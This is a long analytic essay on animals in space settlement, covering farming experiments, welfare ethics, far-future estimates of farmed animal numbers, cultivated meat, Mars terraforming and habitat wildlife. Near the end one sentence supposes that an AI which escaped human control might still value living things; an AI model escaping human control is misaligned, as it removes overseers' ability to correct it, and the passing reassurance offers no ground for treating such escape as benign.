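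Researchers at Okayama University of Science studied whether young shrimp could find food without gravity. Weightlessness is often simulated with a clinostat, a device that rotates its contents so that no direction stays "down". Life.ru's *И снятся нам водоросли у дома* reports that ordinary clinostats turned slowly enough for fish to right themselves, so the team built a faster one. It filmed young shrimp feeding inside and found changes in the activity of some genes. In a later test, brine shrimp about a millimetre long kept eating microalgae for four days. Tomaswick (2026), in *Scientists are Teaching Shrimp to Eat in Microgravity for Future Moon Bases*, says the researchers consider crustaceans good candidates for a food chain in space. Four days of feeding is weak evidence for that, especially since a clinostat disorients an animal without removing its weight.

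Other projects would use animals as equipment. In April 2026, a company demonstrated a prototype oyster tank for cleaning astronauts' water (Howell, 2026, *Could future astronauts use oysters as water filters?*). Student engineers, including the Canadian group Team Insecta, have taken an interest in crickets. The Planetary Society (2024) interviewed the team about using crickets to start agriculture in space.

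Raising chickens beyond Earth has so far been only a classroom exercise. In 2022 North Carolina State University began recruiting schoolteachers for "Nuggets on Mars", a year-long programme apparently funded by the US Department of Agriculture. Teachers would study poultry science and the difficulties of raising chickens on Mars, then write a unit in which their pupils look for solutions. The programme teaches children to regard chickens on Mars as an engineering problem.

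### What space agencies are funding

*Feeding One Million People on Mars*, a 2019 paper by the geologist Kevin Cannon and the planetary scientist Daniel Britt, is the best-known recent plan for feeding a large settlement. It models a growing population, the calories it needs and the land each food takes up, as local production gradually replaces imports from Earth. According to the paper's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, the diet consists of plants, insects and the products of cellular agriculture, which makes meat or fish from animal cells grown in vats. In the model, the settlement becomes self-sufficient within 100 years. A news report at the time said that Cannon and Britt thought ordinary livestock impractical on Mars in the near term, partly because they would be difficult to ship.

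Funding has gone to both insect farming and cultured cells, and the choice between them is important for animals. In 2021 NASA and the Canadian Space Agency gave the first awards in their Deep Space Food Challenge, a competition to develop food systems for long missions. Two of the Canadian projects and two of the 18 American ones farmed insects, and another American project farmed fish. Another American winner, a team at Tufts University near Boston, grows meat from insect cells. According to Tufts Now's *In NASA's Quest to Feed Astronauts in Deep Space* (2022), the researchers consider it an ideal protein for journeys that may last years.

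By the final round in 2024, most of the leading entries relied on plants, fungi or microbes. Solar Foods, a Finnish company that grows edible bacteria on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, won in the international category. Nolux, a Californian team, took a second prize for growing plant and fungal foods without natural photosynthesis. However, the $750,000 American grand prize went to Interstellar Lab for automated chambers that grow vegetables, microgreens and insects. The insects were meant to supply micronutrients, so their numbers might be small, but the judges clearly did not count them against the design.

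The agencies' next large project is a demonstrator on Earth for growing crops on the Moon. In September 2026, NASA (2026) announced that it had signed a statement of intent with the Canadian and German space agencies to prepare it. Growing crops can still involve animals. Paul (2026) reports that potatoes grown in moon dirt were as nutritious as ordinary ones, but that the dirt needed worms. A settlement that grew its plants in nutrient solution could do without worms.

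### Confinement, emergencies and a good life

Most of the harms of space farming, such as crowding, disease and slaughter, would be familiar from Earth. Some would be new or worse, because animals would live with unfamiliar gravity and more radiation, and would have nowhere else to go if a pump or a heater failed. They would also be the first to die in a crisis. Heppenheimer's plan for a total crop failure is to butcher every animal that the farm could not feed beyond the next two weeks. He also suggested that in weightless conditions fish might live without water, "swimming" through very humid air because their gills would no longer collapse, but he didn't consider what that would be like for the fish.

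*Animal welfare issues in space settlement expeditions* (Pozzebon, 2024) is one of the first academic papers to take up such questions. Pozzebon, a philosopher at the University of Trieste in Italy, considers four reasons for taking animals: food, research, companionship and giving endangered species a new home. He judges each use by whether it leaves an animal able to lead a good life, rather than starting from animal rights, and argues that "mere survival" is not enough. He reasons that people can choose a hard life on another planet, at least in the first generation, but animals can't, so nobody should impose on them a life whose only merit is survival.

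Pozzebon argues that farming fails this test even if it is painless, because killing an animal deprives it of whatever good experiences it would have had. He accepts that this argument also applies on Earth, since he believes the same moral principles hold everywhere, and he argues that if settlers could live well on plants, so could many of us. Readers who think a painless death does not harm an animal will reject this part. They could still accept his objections about confinement and about the settlement's early years, when people's needs would come first.

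Settlers might edit animals' genes to help them resist radiation or tolerate low gravity, and some philosophers have discussed removing livestock's capacity to feel pain. Pozzebon thinks editing could have unintended effects and would not address his objection to killing animals, so he finds it simpler not to bring them. He would rule out all missions that use complex animals until both gene editing and terraforming work well, and he would still oppose farming animals after that.

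This standard requires evidence that researchers have barely begun to collect. Lunar Hatch has counted how many eggs hatch, measured how much oxygen they use and checked the larvae for damaged DNA. These measurements show whether the fish can survive the journey. To find out whether the fish could live well, researchers would have to study how adults behave at the densities and gravity of a lunar tank, and whether they show signs of chronic stress. Work on everything except the effects of lunar gravity could start on Earth.

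Pozzebon concentrates on mammals and expressly leaves out invertebrates. He names tardigrades, microscopic animals that have already flown in space, but the exclusion also covers the crickets, shrimps and oysters in current projects. Leaving them out is understandable in a first paper, since nobody knows what a good life is for a cricket. But cost and shipping weight already make farming mammals in space unlikely, at least at first. Designers of insect farms would have to work out what a good life is for their animals, a question Pozzebon leaves open. In a settlement of 100 people living on crickets, it would apply to 29 million crickets a year.

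## How many animals might be farmed beyond Earth

Feeding 100 settlers on chicken would kill a few thousand birds a year, far below the scale of an s-risk. Farming beyond Earth could reach that scale only if the human population grew enormously and kept eating animals. Yip Fai Tse's *Why the expected numbers of farmed animals in the far future might be huge* (2022) estimates how many animals that might involve. Tse, who was working with the philosopher Peter Singer on AI in livestock farming, was replying to longtermists who had told him that factory farming would not last long enough to matter because something more efficient was bound to replace it.

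### Tse's calculation

Tse first estimated that people kill 80 billion land animals, 92 billion farmed fish, 260 billion shrimps and a trillion insects a year, using the lowest figure wherever his sources gave a range. Divided among the 7.6 billion people alive in 2017, that is about 23 vertebrates and 166 invertebrates per person a year, or roughly 1,600 vertebrates and 12,000 invertebrates over an average life of 72 years.

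He then multiplied these by the number of people who might live in future and by two guesses:

animals killed = human lives × animals per life today × R × p

Here R is the future level of farming per person as a fraction of the 2017 level, and p is the probability that farming continues at that level. For simplicity, Tse chose one level for each case and treated every other outcome as no farming. For a settled solar system, he guessed a 10% chance that people would farm vertebrates at 10% of the 2017 level, so R × p is 1%. For invertebrates, he guessed a 20% chance of farming at half the 2017 level, so R × p is 10%.

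| How far people spread | Human lives | Vertebrate factor | Vertebrates killed | Invertebrate factor | Invertebrates killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 15% | 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 50% | 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Solar system | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1% | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10% | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 0.5% | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 2.5% | 7.5 × 10<sup>36</sup> |
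| All reachable galaxies | 5 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 0.05% | 4 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 0.5% | 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> |

The table corrects Tse's figure for the solar system from 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> vertebrates to 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> × 1,600 × 0.01. Leaving out the 10% probability would produce his number. The Earth-only row also has two versions. One copy of the post lists a factor of 15% among the guesses but uses 6% in the final calculation, which gives 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> vertebrates instead of 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

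These are expected values, averaged over very different possible futures. On Tse's guesses, a settled solar system has a 90% chance of farming no vertebrates and a 10% chance of killing 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The probability-weighted average, spread over 2.5 billion years, is about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> a year, nearly two million times the number that people killed in 2017.

The number of animals per life is the firmest part of the estimate. The more recent counts given earlier would change it to about 2,000 vertebrates and 10,000 invertebrates. Insect farming could still change the invertebrate number a great deal. According to *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, invertebrates could make up 95% of the farmed animals slaughtered that year, compared with 88% in Tse's baseline, but the forecast depends heavily on whether insect farms continue to attract investment.

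### Where the human numbers come from

Tse credited his population figures to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They come from *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report by Newberry (2021), a researcher there. Newberry expected Earth to support at least 11 billion people for about a million years, or 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives at 11 billion per century. For the solar system, he reasoned that energy would limit the population. The sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so a civilisation that captured all of it could support about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people at a time. He took its average lifespan to be 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries, which gives 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> lives, ten times Tse's number.

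The Milky Way figure is also ten times too low. Newberry's 10<sup>25</sup> lives per century over 2.5 trillion years comes to 2.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> lives. For all reachable galaxies, his report gives 10<sup>46</sup> in the text and 10<sup>45</sup> in a table, and Tse's number falls between them.

A more important problem is that Tse wrongly described the figures as already allowing for the chance that settlement fails. Newberry calculated how many people would live if humanity filled the solar system, and left readers to supply their own probability that it would. Unless Tse's guesses about farming already include that probability, his totals are too high. Newberry's example of a very sceptical reader puts the chance of settling the solar system at 1 in 10,000.

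Newberry's figures for space also assume that all the available energy supports biological people. He counts digital people separately, and any energy used for them would reduce the number of people who eat.

### How much the guesses matter

The calculation is one long multiplication, so the effect of changing an input is easy to see. The table below starts from the corrected estimate for vertebrates in the solar system and makes one change at a time, except in the last row.

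| Assumption | Vertebrates killed | Compared with Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| Tse's guesses | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 30 billion times |
| Newberry's inputs for human lives | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 300 billion times |
| A 1% chance of farming instead of 10% | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 billion times |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of settlement | 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 million times |
| One person in a million is biological | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 30,000 times |
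| The last three changes together | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.3 times |

No single doubt in the table makes space matter less than Earth, but three together do. The exact chance of farming also matters much less than whether enormous numbers of biological people ever live in space, and someone who is sure they won't can ignore the rest of the calculation.

Tse defends using small probabilities by pointing out that longtermists do the same for humans. He quotes the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which argued that even a 5% chance of civilisation lasting ten million generations means 500,000 future generations on average. If that is a good reason to care about future people, the same reasoning applies to the animals they might farm. *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2022) also appeals to the expected number of future animals and the likelihood that they will suffer. Tse's appeal to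 consistency doesn't show that this reasoning is sound, and a reader who distrusts tiny chances of vast outcomes can reject it for people and animals alike.

### A second estimate, of 8 × 10<sup>46</sup>

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reaches a number of similar size with a simpler calculation. It assumes that settlers reach 10<sup>21</sup> stars, with 1,000 inhabited planets around each, some of them artificial. It also assumes that settlers on every planet slaughter 80 billion land animals a year, as people do on Earth, for a trillion years. Multiplying these numbers gives 8 × 10<sup>46</sup> animals.

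This is only 20 times Tse's figure for the vertebrates of all reachable galaxies, but their closeness isn't evidence that either is right. Without his factor of 0.05%, Tse's total would be 8 × 10<sup>48</sup>, a hundred times the blogger's. The blogger doesn't discount for the chance that any of this happens, but assumes far fewer people per star. A thousand Earths around a star is a tiny fraction of the two billion that its energy could supply on Newberry's reasoning.

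The blogger separately guesses that there is a 60% chance that people will eventually abolish factory farming. Applying that guess would reduce the estimate to about 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> animals, still assuming that people settle the reachable universe. Both estimates show how large the harm could be if people kept their present habits and took them everywhere, but neither contains evidence that they would.

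### Efficiency, taste and other uses for animals

People who expect animal farming to disappear usually argue that animals need much more land than soybeans. This argument is strong for a cramped early base but weaker for a rich society with the energy of a whole star, because people already pay for inefficient things they like. Tse cites silk, whose production kept growing as people became wealthier, and notes that coffee and chocolate cause more carbon emissions than pork, chicken or fish.

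Tse also thinks that people who make the efficiency argument have cows in mind. Some fish and invertebrates need less than 1.7 kilograms of feed per kilogram gained, and a few need less than one. One reader objected that mass can't come from nothing. He replied that flesh contains a lot of water while feed is mostly dry, so the ratio can fall below one by weight, but never in calories or protein.

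AI could make farming more efficient still. Tse describes "precision livestock farming", in which software uses data from cameras and sensors to check animals for illness, injury and pregnancy. Farms use it to save feed, reduce deaths and keep more animals in the same space. Breeders are also trying to use AI to select faster-growing animals. Better technology would make meat cheaper, but it could not bring the cost of feeding animals below the cost of the crops they eat. Whether it keeps animal farming going therefore depends on how much people want meat and what else can satisfy them.

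People also farm animals for reasons other than food. Tse was most worried about organs, because scientists are trying to grow human organs inside pigs. That possibility alone led him to double his probability of vertebrate farming on Earth and multiply it by five for settlements beyond Earth. Two pigs per person would be an eighth of his expected figure for the solar system, 16 vertebrates per person, though only about 0.1% of the 1,600 vertebrates now farmed per person over a lifetime.

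Pet fish could matter even more. China produced 5.35 billion ornamental fish in 2018, about four per person. Tse guesses that the long-run average might be 0.2 per person a year, or about 14 in a lifetime, which would nearly equal his entire estimate for vertebrates in the solar system. He admits that keeping such fish would be harder in space. Still, his estimate is low enough that pet fish could account for most of it, so showing that settlers would give up meat wouldn't be enough to dismiss it.

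Settlements might also keep animals as insurance. One reader of Tse's post imagined a distant colony of digital people that kept some biological humans, farmland and a natural ecosystem in case its advanced technology failed. If 5% of 100 colonies collapsed and resumed factory farming, there would be five times as much of it as on Earth today. The same reader suggested that a failed colony could instead be resettled from elsewhere. A colony could also store seeds, since crops would feed survivors sooner than livestock would.

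Another essayist is about 75% certain that farms in space will eventually be feasible if humans settle there. The essayist notes that packaged food may keep for five to seven years, while a return trip to Saturn's moons could take well over a decade. That is a good reason to grow food on the way, but not to raise animals. The essayist adds that sending settlers meat from Earth would mean more farming on Earth.

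### Whether advanced AI would solve cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells in tanks, could satisfy demand for meat without farming animals. Many people expect AI to make it cheap, but Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) reports considerable disagreement about when, if ever, it will replace ordinary meat at scale. In March 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held *AGI & Animals Debate Week* on the claim that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals too, and several contributors wrote about meat.

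*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* (2026) estimates a more than 20% chance that AI will work out how to make competitive cultivated meat within about 15 years. The cells divide every 20 to 70 hours, so automated laboratories could run many experiments quickly, and different teams could work on separate problems in parallel. Companies would still have to build the factories and persuade people to eat the product. Its status under Islamic law could affect up to two billion Muslims. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority, approved cultivated meat under certain conditions, which existing producers don't yet meet.

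*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* goes through the obstacles one by one. At current productivity, making 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the tank capacity of the entire pharmaceutical industry. Regulators have to approve each product in each country, and seven American states, Italy and Hungary have banned or restricted it. The post then shows how quickly reasonable odds shrink when everything has to go right:

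0.95 (science) × 0.85 (manufacturing) × 0.50 (regulators) × 0.40 (politics) × 0.70 (consumers) ≈ 0.11

The author offers these numbers as examples, not a forecast. Multiplying them assumes that the obstacles are independent, but overcoming one could make the next easier or provoke more opposition. A commenter added that governments can impose and lift bans many times, so it makes more sense to ask where the process will eventually settle. Another thought that AI far more capable than humans would soon follow AGI and make today's regulators and politics irrelevant. The author accepts that most of the conclusions fail in that case.

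The sequence also matters less for space than for Earth. A ten-year delay in approving cultivated meat would affect a vast number of animals now, but it would be insignificant over 2.5 billion years unless farming became locked in during the delay. New settlements would have no barns to protect and no farmers' lobby, but their residents would bring their tastes with them, so the last factor in the multiplication is the most relevant.

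People disagree most about consumers' tastes in meat. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* gives an 80% chance that someone develops good cultivated meat and a 70% chance that it then replaces factory farming, or 56% overall. It notes that only about 13% of people in the United States and Britain say they would prefer it to ordinary meat. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts the 80% but lowers the second figure to 40%, or 32% overall, because the robots and cheap equipment that make cultivated meat affordable would also make animal farming cheaper. If a year's supply of one kind of meat cost $10 and the other $10.25, a millionaire wouldn't notice the difference. People would choose the kind they liked more, and many like food they consider natural.

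Surveys are poor evidence of future demand for cultivated meat, because hardly anyone has tasted it and attitudes often soften once a technology is familiar. Commenters on these posts also pointed out that producers might prefer cultivated meat because it avoids disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses, and that chefs could design cuts no animal can grow. But a better product doesn't always replace the old one. *Cultivating doubt* claims that when industrial chicken farming arrived, people ate chicken in addition to other meats. A reader disputed this, citing a chart in which chicken seemed to have displaced about 40% of beef, but even that would leave most of the beef.

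*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* offers some hope for the animals. Good treatment costs money, but that cost might become negligible in a very rich society. Farms could then treat animals much better without being any smaller. The post notes that people already decline to make many cheap improvements, so this is a possibility rather than a prediction.

### Settlers who would not need food

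All these arguments assume that biological humans will continue to exist in large numbers. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* states this assumption explicitly, and several people who work on AI safety replied that they expected otherwise. One wrote that even in good outcomes, biological humans might survive as a small group without much influence, like the Amish today. Another gave the example of a company that wants to mine Venus. It could spend a fortune making the planet habitable for human miners, or it could send robots, which don't need food.

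Tse acknowledged in a note added to his post that his numbers depend heavily on whether digital people fill the universe. The only reason he could think of for digital people to breed animals was to extract materials from a planet. A reader answered that mining is a mechanical job for which animals would be of little use. A better reason to doubt that digital people will fill the universe is that laws or customs might keep humans in jobs that machines do better, as they have for some dock workers at American ports. It is also possible that only biological beings can be conscious, and one animal advocate put the chance of this at perhaps 15%. If only biological beings can be conscious, probes might carry genetic data and start biological civilisations elsewhere.

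Neither possibility justifies some people's certainty that farming will end. But both suggest that Tse should have included digital people in the calculation from the beginning. The 32% and 56% figures for cultivated meat can't replace his 10% guess for the solar system, because they leave out the chance that most settlers never eat.

### Would the first settlers set the menu?

If biological people do settle space, technology enthusiasts might found colonies without livestock. The person who expressed this hope compared such founders to the early environmentalists, whose opposition to nuclear power still influences green politics. Shortages could reinforce the effect, since a base without room for animals would develop a cuisine without them, which the settlers' descendants might keep after becoming rich.

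Scarcity could also have the opposite effect by making expensive meat a status symbol, although few people would then eat it often. Early habits also might not last. The argument's author concedes that it works mainly if civilisation does not become digital, and that the founders' tastes might fade even then. The exception would be the lock-in described for probes, in which one society quickly sends colonists to many galaxies and can't change the plan afterwards.

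## Terraformed planets and space habitats with wildlife

Settlers could bring wild animals to space simply because they wanted forests and birdsong around them. One way to provide these is terraforming, which means making a whole planet habitable. Most studies of terraforming concern Mars, which has water ice and about as much surface area as Earth's continents. Its average temperature is about −63°C, and its air pressure is about 6 millibars, compared with about 1,000 on Earth.

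The usual plan for terraforming a planet is to warm it until ice melts, introduce microbes and then plants, wait while they add oxygen to the air, and introduce animals last, if at all.

### Warming Mars

Many early plans to terraform Mars relied on carbon dioxide already there. Releasing some of it would warm the planet, and the warming would release more. Jakosky and Edwards (2018), in *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars*, used twenty years of spacecraft data to estimate how much each known store could supply.

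| Where the carbon dioxide is | Pressure it could add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ice at the south pole | about 6 millibars | little, since heating would release it |
| Trapped inside polar water ice | 150 millibars at the very most | nobody has found any there |
| Stuck to grains of soil | up to 40 millibars | settlers would have to heat the whole planet to a depth of 100 metres |
| Carbonate rock near the surface | about 12 millibars | strip-mining, then heating to 300°C |
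| Carbonate rock deep down | perhaps 1,000 millibars | out of reach |

Jakosky and Edwards concluded that Mars's atmosphere could realistically reach about 20 millibars, which would warm the planet by less than 10°C. Stable liquid water would require about 60°C of warming and roughly 1,000 millibars of carbon dioxide. Much of the planet's early atmosphere has escaped into space, so they judged terraforming impossible with present technology.

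Supporters of terraforming now largely accept these figures and propose to warm Mars by other means. Mars loses much of its heat as infrared light at wavelengths that carbon dioxide does not block. *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite and colleagues, 2024) proposes metal rods about 9 micrometres long, which would block those wavelengths while letting most sunlight through. Using fluorinated greenhouse gases instead would take a great deal of fluorine, which is scarce on Mars.

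*The case for Mars terraforming research* (DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues, 2025) argued that such methods could warm the planet by 30°C well within this century, enough for ice to begin melting in places. Jakosky and Edwards's figure is 60°C because their goal is higher, and that much warming would bring the average temperature close to the melting point.

*A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares the rods with two methods of warming small areas. A three-centimetre layer of aerogel, a very light transparent insulator, can warm the ground beneath it by more than 60°C. Shipping enough to cover one square kilometre would cost about $6 billion, even if freight to Mars fell from $100,000 a kilogram to $2,000. Mirrors in orbit could double the sunlight on a circle one kilometre in radius for about $3.5 billion. Only the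 rods look affordable for a whole planet. At least 3 million tonnes of them would have to be in the air at any time, so factories on Mars would have to make them.

The rods would also need constant replacement because they fall out of the air. Earlier climate models used a supply of 30 to 60 litres a second, or roughly 2.5 to 5 million tonnes of aluminium a year. In *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, Landefeld and Lesch (2026) simulated Mars without this resupply. They replaced the natural dust with a single dose of aluminium particles and placed a large ice sheet in the Hellas Basin, the planet's deepest depression. Over a Martian year, the planet averaged about 3°C colder than in a run that kept the dust, and 12% of its atmosphere froze onto the ground.

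Both runs had the same ice sheet, so the ice alone can't explain the difference. Landefeld and Lesch replaced the dust, which itself affects the climate, and did not replenish the particles as they settled. Their result is a warning about interruptions, but it is weak evidence about the continuous supply that supporters propose. They say that it demonstrates neither success nor outright failure. Kite and colleagues likewise assume that Mars would need warming indefinitely, with no tipping point after which it would stay warm by itself.

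### Air that animals could breathe

Warming Mars is easier than giving it a breathable atmosphere. Turyshev (2026), in *Terraforming Mars*, calculated that each millibar of pressure takes about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of gas. Even at 63 millibars, the minimum pressure that keeps a person's body fluids from boiling, the atmosphere would have to be ten times heavier than it is now. Oxygen at Earth's level, about 210 millibars, would weigh 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> kilograms. Splitting enough water to make it would take at least 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> joules, an average of 380 terawatts for a thousand years, while humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. Turyshev found no credible route to breathable open air without centuries of planetary-scale industry, but thought that covered areas were plausible much sooner.

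Turyshev's figures are for machines, but Stork and DeBenedictis (2025), in *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming, 2025 Workshop Summary*, would use plants and microbes, aiming for an atmosphere of about 150 millibars of nearly pure oxygen. People could breathe this without a mask, and the planet would have an alpine climate, with lakes and seas over 5–10% of its surface. Stork and DeBenedictis estimate that warming the planet could take 30 years and producing the oxygen 10,000.

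The oxygen estimate looks optimistic. By Turyshev's energy figure, producing 150 millibars of oxygen in 10,000 years would require about 27 terawatts, or 0.17% of the sunlight that Mars absorbs. Plants on Earth store a broadly similar share of the sunlight they get, but animals, fungi and bacteria consume nearly all of that growth and use up the oxygen again. Life on Mars would therefore have to store about as large a share of its sunlight as plants on Earth do, despite the cold, and most of what grew would have to be buried. Stork and DeBenedictis also say that nobody knows whether Mars has enough carbon, iron and sulphate to lock away the hydrogen left over from splitting water.

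### When animals would arrive

The first organisms outdoors would be microbes. DeBenedictis and colleagues list the main stresses as low pressure, toxic salts (perchlorates), cold, radiation and very salty water. Different microbes on Earth tolerate each of these, and the task would be to combine the tolerances in one organism. Plants would follow, perhaps including trees, "but not necessarily animal life".

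Large animals couldn't live in the open until there was enough oxygen, which on these estimates is thousands of years away. Many insects and soil animals need much less oxygen than mammals, so they could live there earlier. Tomasik cites the terraforming researcher Martyn Fogg, who expected animal life on Mars to remain a distant but not impossible prospect.

Terraforming doesn't seem to need animals. Microbes and fungi can break down dead plants, and many plants pollinate themselves or rely on the wind. Oxygen builds up only if plant matter stays buried, so animals that ate it would slow the buildup. Some animals would still be useful, such as bees for certain crops or worms for the soil. But a settlement could probably create a living planet without sentient life, unless microbes or plants turned out to be sentient.

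Animals could live in domes on Mars while the rest of the planet was still frozen. A dome 100 metres tall holds about 200 times less oxygen per square metre of ground than an open Martian atmosphere at the same pressure, and DeBenedictis and colleagues think plants or machines could fill one with oxygen in a year or two. Kite and colleagues quote a 2025 US National Academies report recommending that early crews do research on Mars as part of "an integrated ecosystem of plants, microbes, and animals".

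The number of animals on a terraformed Mars would depend mostly on its soil. If its soils held as many arthropods per square metre as Earth's do on average, Mars would have about 10<sup>19</sup> of them, roughly doubling the number alive today. A cold, dry planet would probably hold far fewer.

In its ethical debate, the roadmap by Kite and colleagues lists several objections to spreading life, including that Mars may already have life, that a desert shaped over four billion years has value in itself and that the money could be better spent elsewhere. It doesn't mention what life would be like for these animals.

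### Building habitats instead of changing planets

People living in domes might question whether they need to be on a planet. O'Neill's rotating cylinders would provide Earth's full gravity, whereas Mars has only 38% of it. They could also be closer to the sun and to customers on Earth.

The strongest argument for space habitats is that they need little material. Almost all of a planet's mass lies far below the surface, where it serves inhabitants only by providing gravity. Mars has about 4 million tonnes of rock for every square metre of ground. A rotating habitat gets its gravity from spinning and needs mainly a shell thick enough to stop radiation, perhaps a few metres of rock, or 10 tonnes per square metre. By this rough comparison, a dismantled planet could provide hundreds of thousands of times more living space than an intact one.

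One widely repeated estimate is that the largest asteroid, Ceres, could supply material for habitats with well over a hundred times Earth's land area. Ceres has a mass of about 9.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms, which is some 63 tonnes per square metre when spread over a hundred times Earth's land area, so the estimate would hold even if most of the asteroid were unusable. Nitrogen and other light elements might be a tighter limit, though an enclosed habitat needs much less air per square metre than an open planet.

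An essayist who makes the case against planets adds that their internal heat hampers manufacturing and computing and that they have earthquakes and volcanoes. The essayist sees a 60% chance that people will reach a habitable planet around another star before they make any world in the solar system broadly habitable. This seems high, because such a planet would be trillions of kilometres away, but it shows how unattractive terraforming can look even to someone who expects interstellar travel.

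Habitats could still have wildlife. If settlers used Ceres to build habitats with 100 times Earth's land area and set aside 1% of it as nature reserves, the reserves would be as large as all of Earth's continents combined.

### Šimčikas's ranking of scenarios

Šimčikas (2022), in *Wild animal welfare in the far future*, compared ways people might affect wild animals over the very long term. In his rough numerical model, terraforming was by far the most important, followed by deliberately sending simple life to other worlds. Wildlife on Earth mattered much less. So did helping animals that might already exist elsewhere, because planets with sentient life are probably much rarer than planets where people could introduce it.

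Šimčikas attributes this result to the scale of the two leading scenarios. People could spread life to thousands, millions or billions of planets, each with quadrillions of animals, for billions of years. The number of planets matters most, because a terraformed planet might have about as many animals as Earth and last about as long. He mentions an estimate that the galaxy has 300 million habitable planets. If there were a 1 in 300,000 chance that settlers would terraform one in a thousand of them, or 300,000 planets, that would add as many expected animals as Earth has. A 1% chance would add 3,000 times as many.

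That is why terraforming still ranks first when the probabilities change a lot. Šimčikas calls the model very speculative and unpolished, but thinks the top two rankings are fairly secure.

The model's ranking depends on terraforming spreading to other stars. Terraforming only Mars would add at most about one more Earth's worth of wildlife, and multiplying that by the chance of success would put terraforming below Earth's own wildlife. One reader of the essay against planets expected this limit, arguing that by the time anyone could send living things to another star, it would be much easier to send machines that needed no terraforming. Anyone convinced by this argument should reject the model's ranking, even if they expect people to terraform Mars.

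Šimčikas left space habitats out of the model because he did not know how to estimate them, but he tentatively thinks they matter more than terraforming. They could be worth more economically, people could design them to suit their preferences, and a project could start small and expand. Judging by Ceres alone, they could also offer much more room, and there are probably many more places to build habitats than planets to terraform.

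He also gives reasons on the other side. Wildlife is more likely to be essential on a terraformed planet, which would also have large areas that people didn't use, such as deep oceans. When he looked briefly at designs for large habitats, he often found discussion of farming but little about wildlife. Virtual reality might satisfy some of people's wish to be in nature. So the case for habitats depends on what share of them settlers would leave to animals, and nobody has good evidence about that.

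Šimčikas also could not rank simulated wildlife or universes that physicists might create in a laboratory. He thinks digital minds probably matter more than any of the biological scenarios.

### When an aligned AI would terraform planets

Aligned AI reliably pursues what its human principals intend, including whatever they intend for animals, so whether it would terraform planets depends on what those people want. Šimčikas thinks many planets could be terraformed if there were a single, very capable, aligned AI and whoever controlled it was interested only in a future with humans and wildlife. He suspects that most people today would prefer this to a galaxy settled by machines, and suggests surveys to check. Kite, a scientist interviewed for Live Science's *Turning the Red Planet green?*, said that expanding into the galaxy would require base camps, and that on this scale a base camp is a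 habitable planet.

AI could also remove much of the delay. Turyshev's energy requirement is enormous for today's industry, but the swarm of solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would gather that much energy in about a tenth of a second. Waste heat would then limit the pace. If half the energy ended up as heat, and the heat reached Mars no faster than the 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts that Kite and colleagues calculate for warming the planet, making the oxygen would take about 30 years. This estimate leaves out moving the water and disposing of the hydrogen, but it suggests the process could take decades instead of the millennia plants would need.

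A civilisation that could terraform Mars could also take it apart to build habitats. An aligned AI would probably not terraform much if its controllers mainly wanted living space, because habitats would give them far more of it. It would also have little reason to terraform if most settlers were digital, or if virtual landscapes satisfied the biological ones. Competition would discourage terraforming too, since a group that kept its planets as parks would fall behind rivals that mined theirs. Large-scale terraforming seems to require controllers who are secure enough to waste material and who care about real planets in particular.

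Terraforming could also happen without aligned AI. If people never built superintelligence, or a world government prevented it, they might terraform planets over hundreds or even millions of years. Šimčikas sees less urgency in that case, because people would have a long time to raise the question of animals. He also thinks an AI that escaped human control might still value living things in some way, since the people who programmed it do.

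### Would the animals be wild or managed?

The essayist who argues against planets also expects animals to be better cared for in new habitats than in the wild on Earth. Humans would choose every species for a purpose. The essayist imagines animals trained to pick up rubbish, fish bred to absorb toxins, and fields of algae that clean the air. Designers short of room would include only as many animals as people needed, and keepers who saw them every day would feel responsible for them. Some wild land might remain in parks, but it would be a small share of the total.

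This argument is partly persuasive. Because a habitat is enclosed, its designers could leave out parasites and predators, and its keepers could use contraception to stop herds from outgrowing their food. Nobody can do that across a continent. Habitats would probably hold few vertebrates, especially where every square metre was expensive.

Individual care by keepers works less well for small animals. At Earth's average density, one hectare of soil contains some 700 million arthropods, too many for keepers to know individually. Growing plants without soil would avoid this problem, but a park meant to feel like a forest would probably use soil.

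It is also doubtful that control leads to care, because farmers already have almost complete control over their chickens. The essayist admits that animal farming is a poor precedent, but expects closer contact to bring some improvement. One reader replied that management would give animals good lives only if people came to care much more about how animals feel, including invertebrates, and never stopped caring. The reader thought such concern might be as forgotten in 5,000 years as worship of the ancient Egyptian gods is now.

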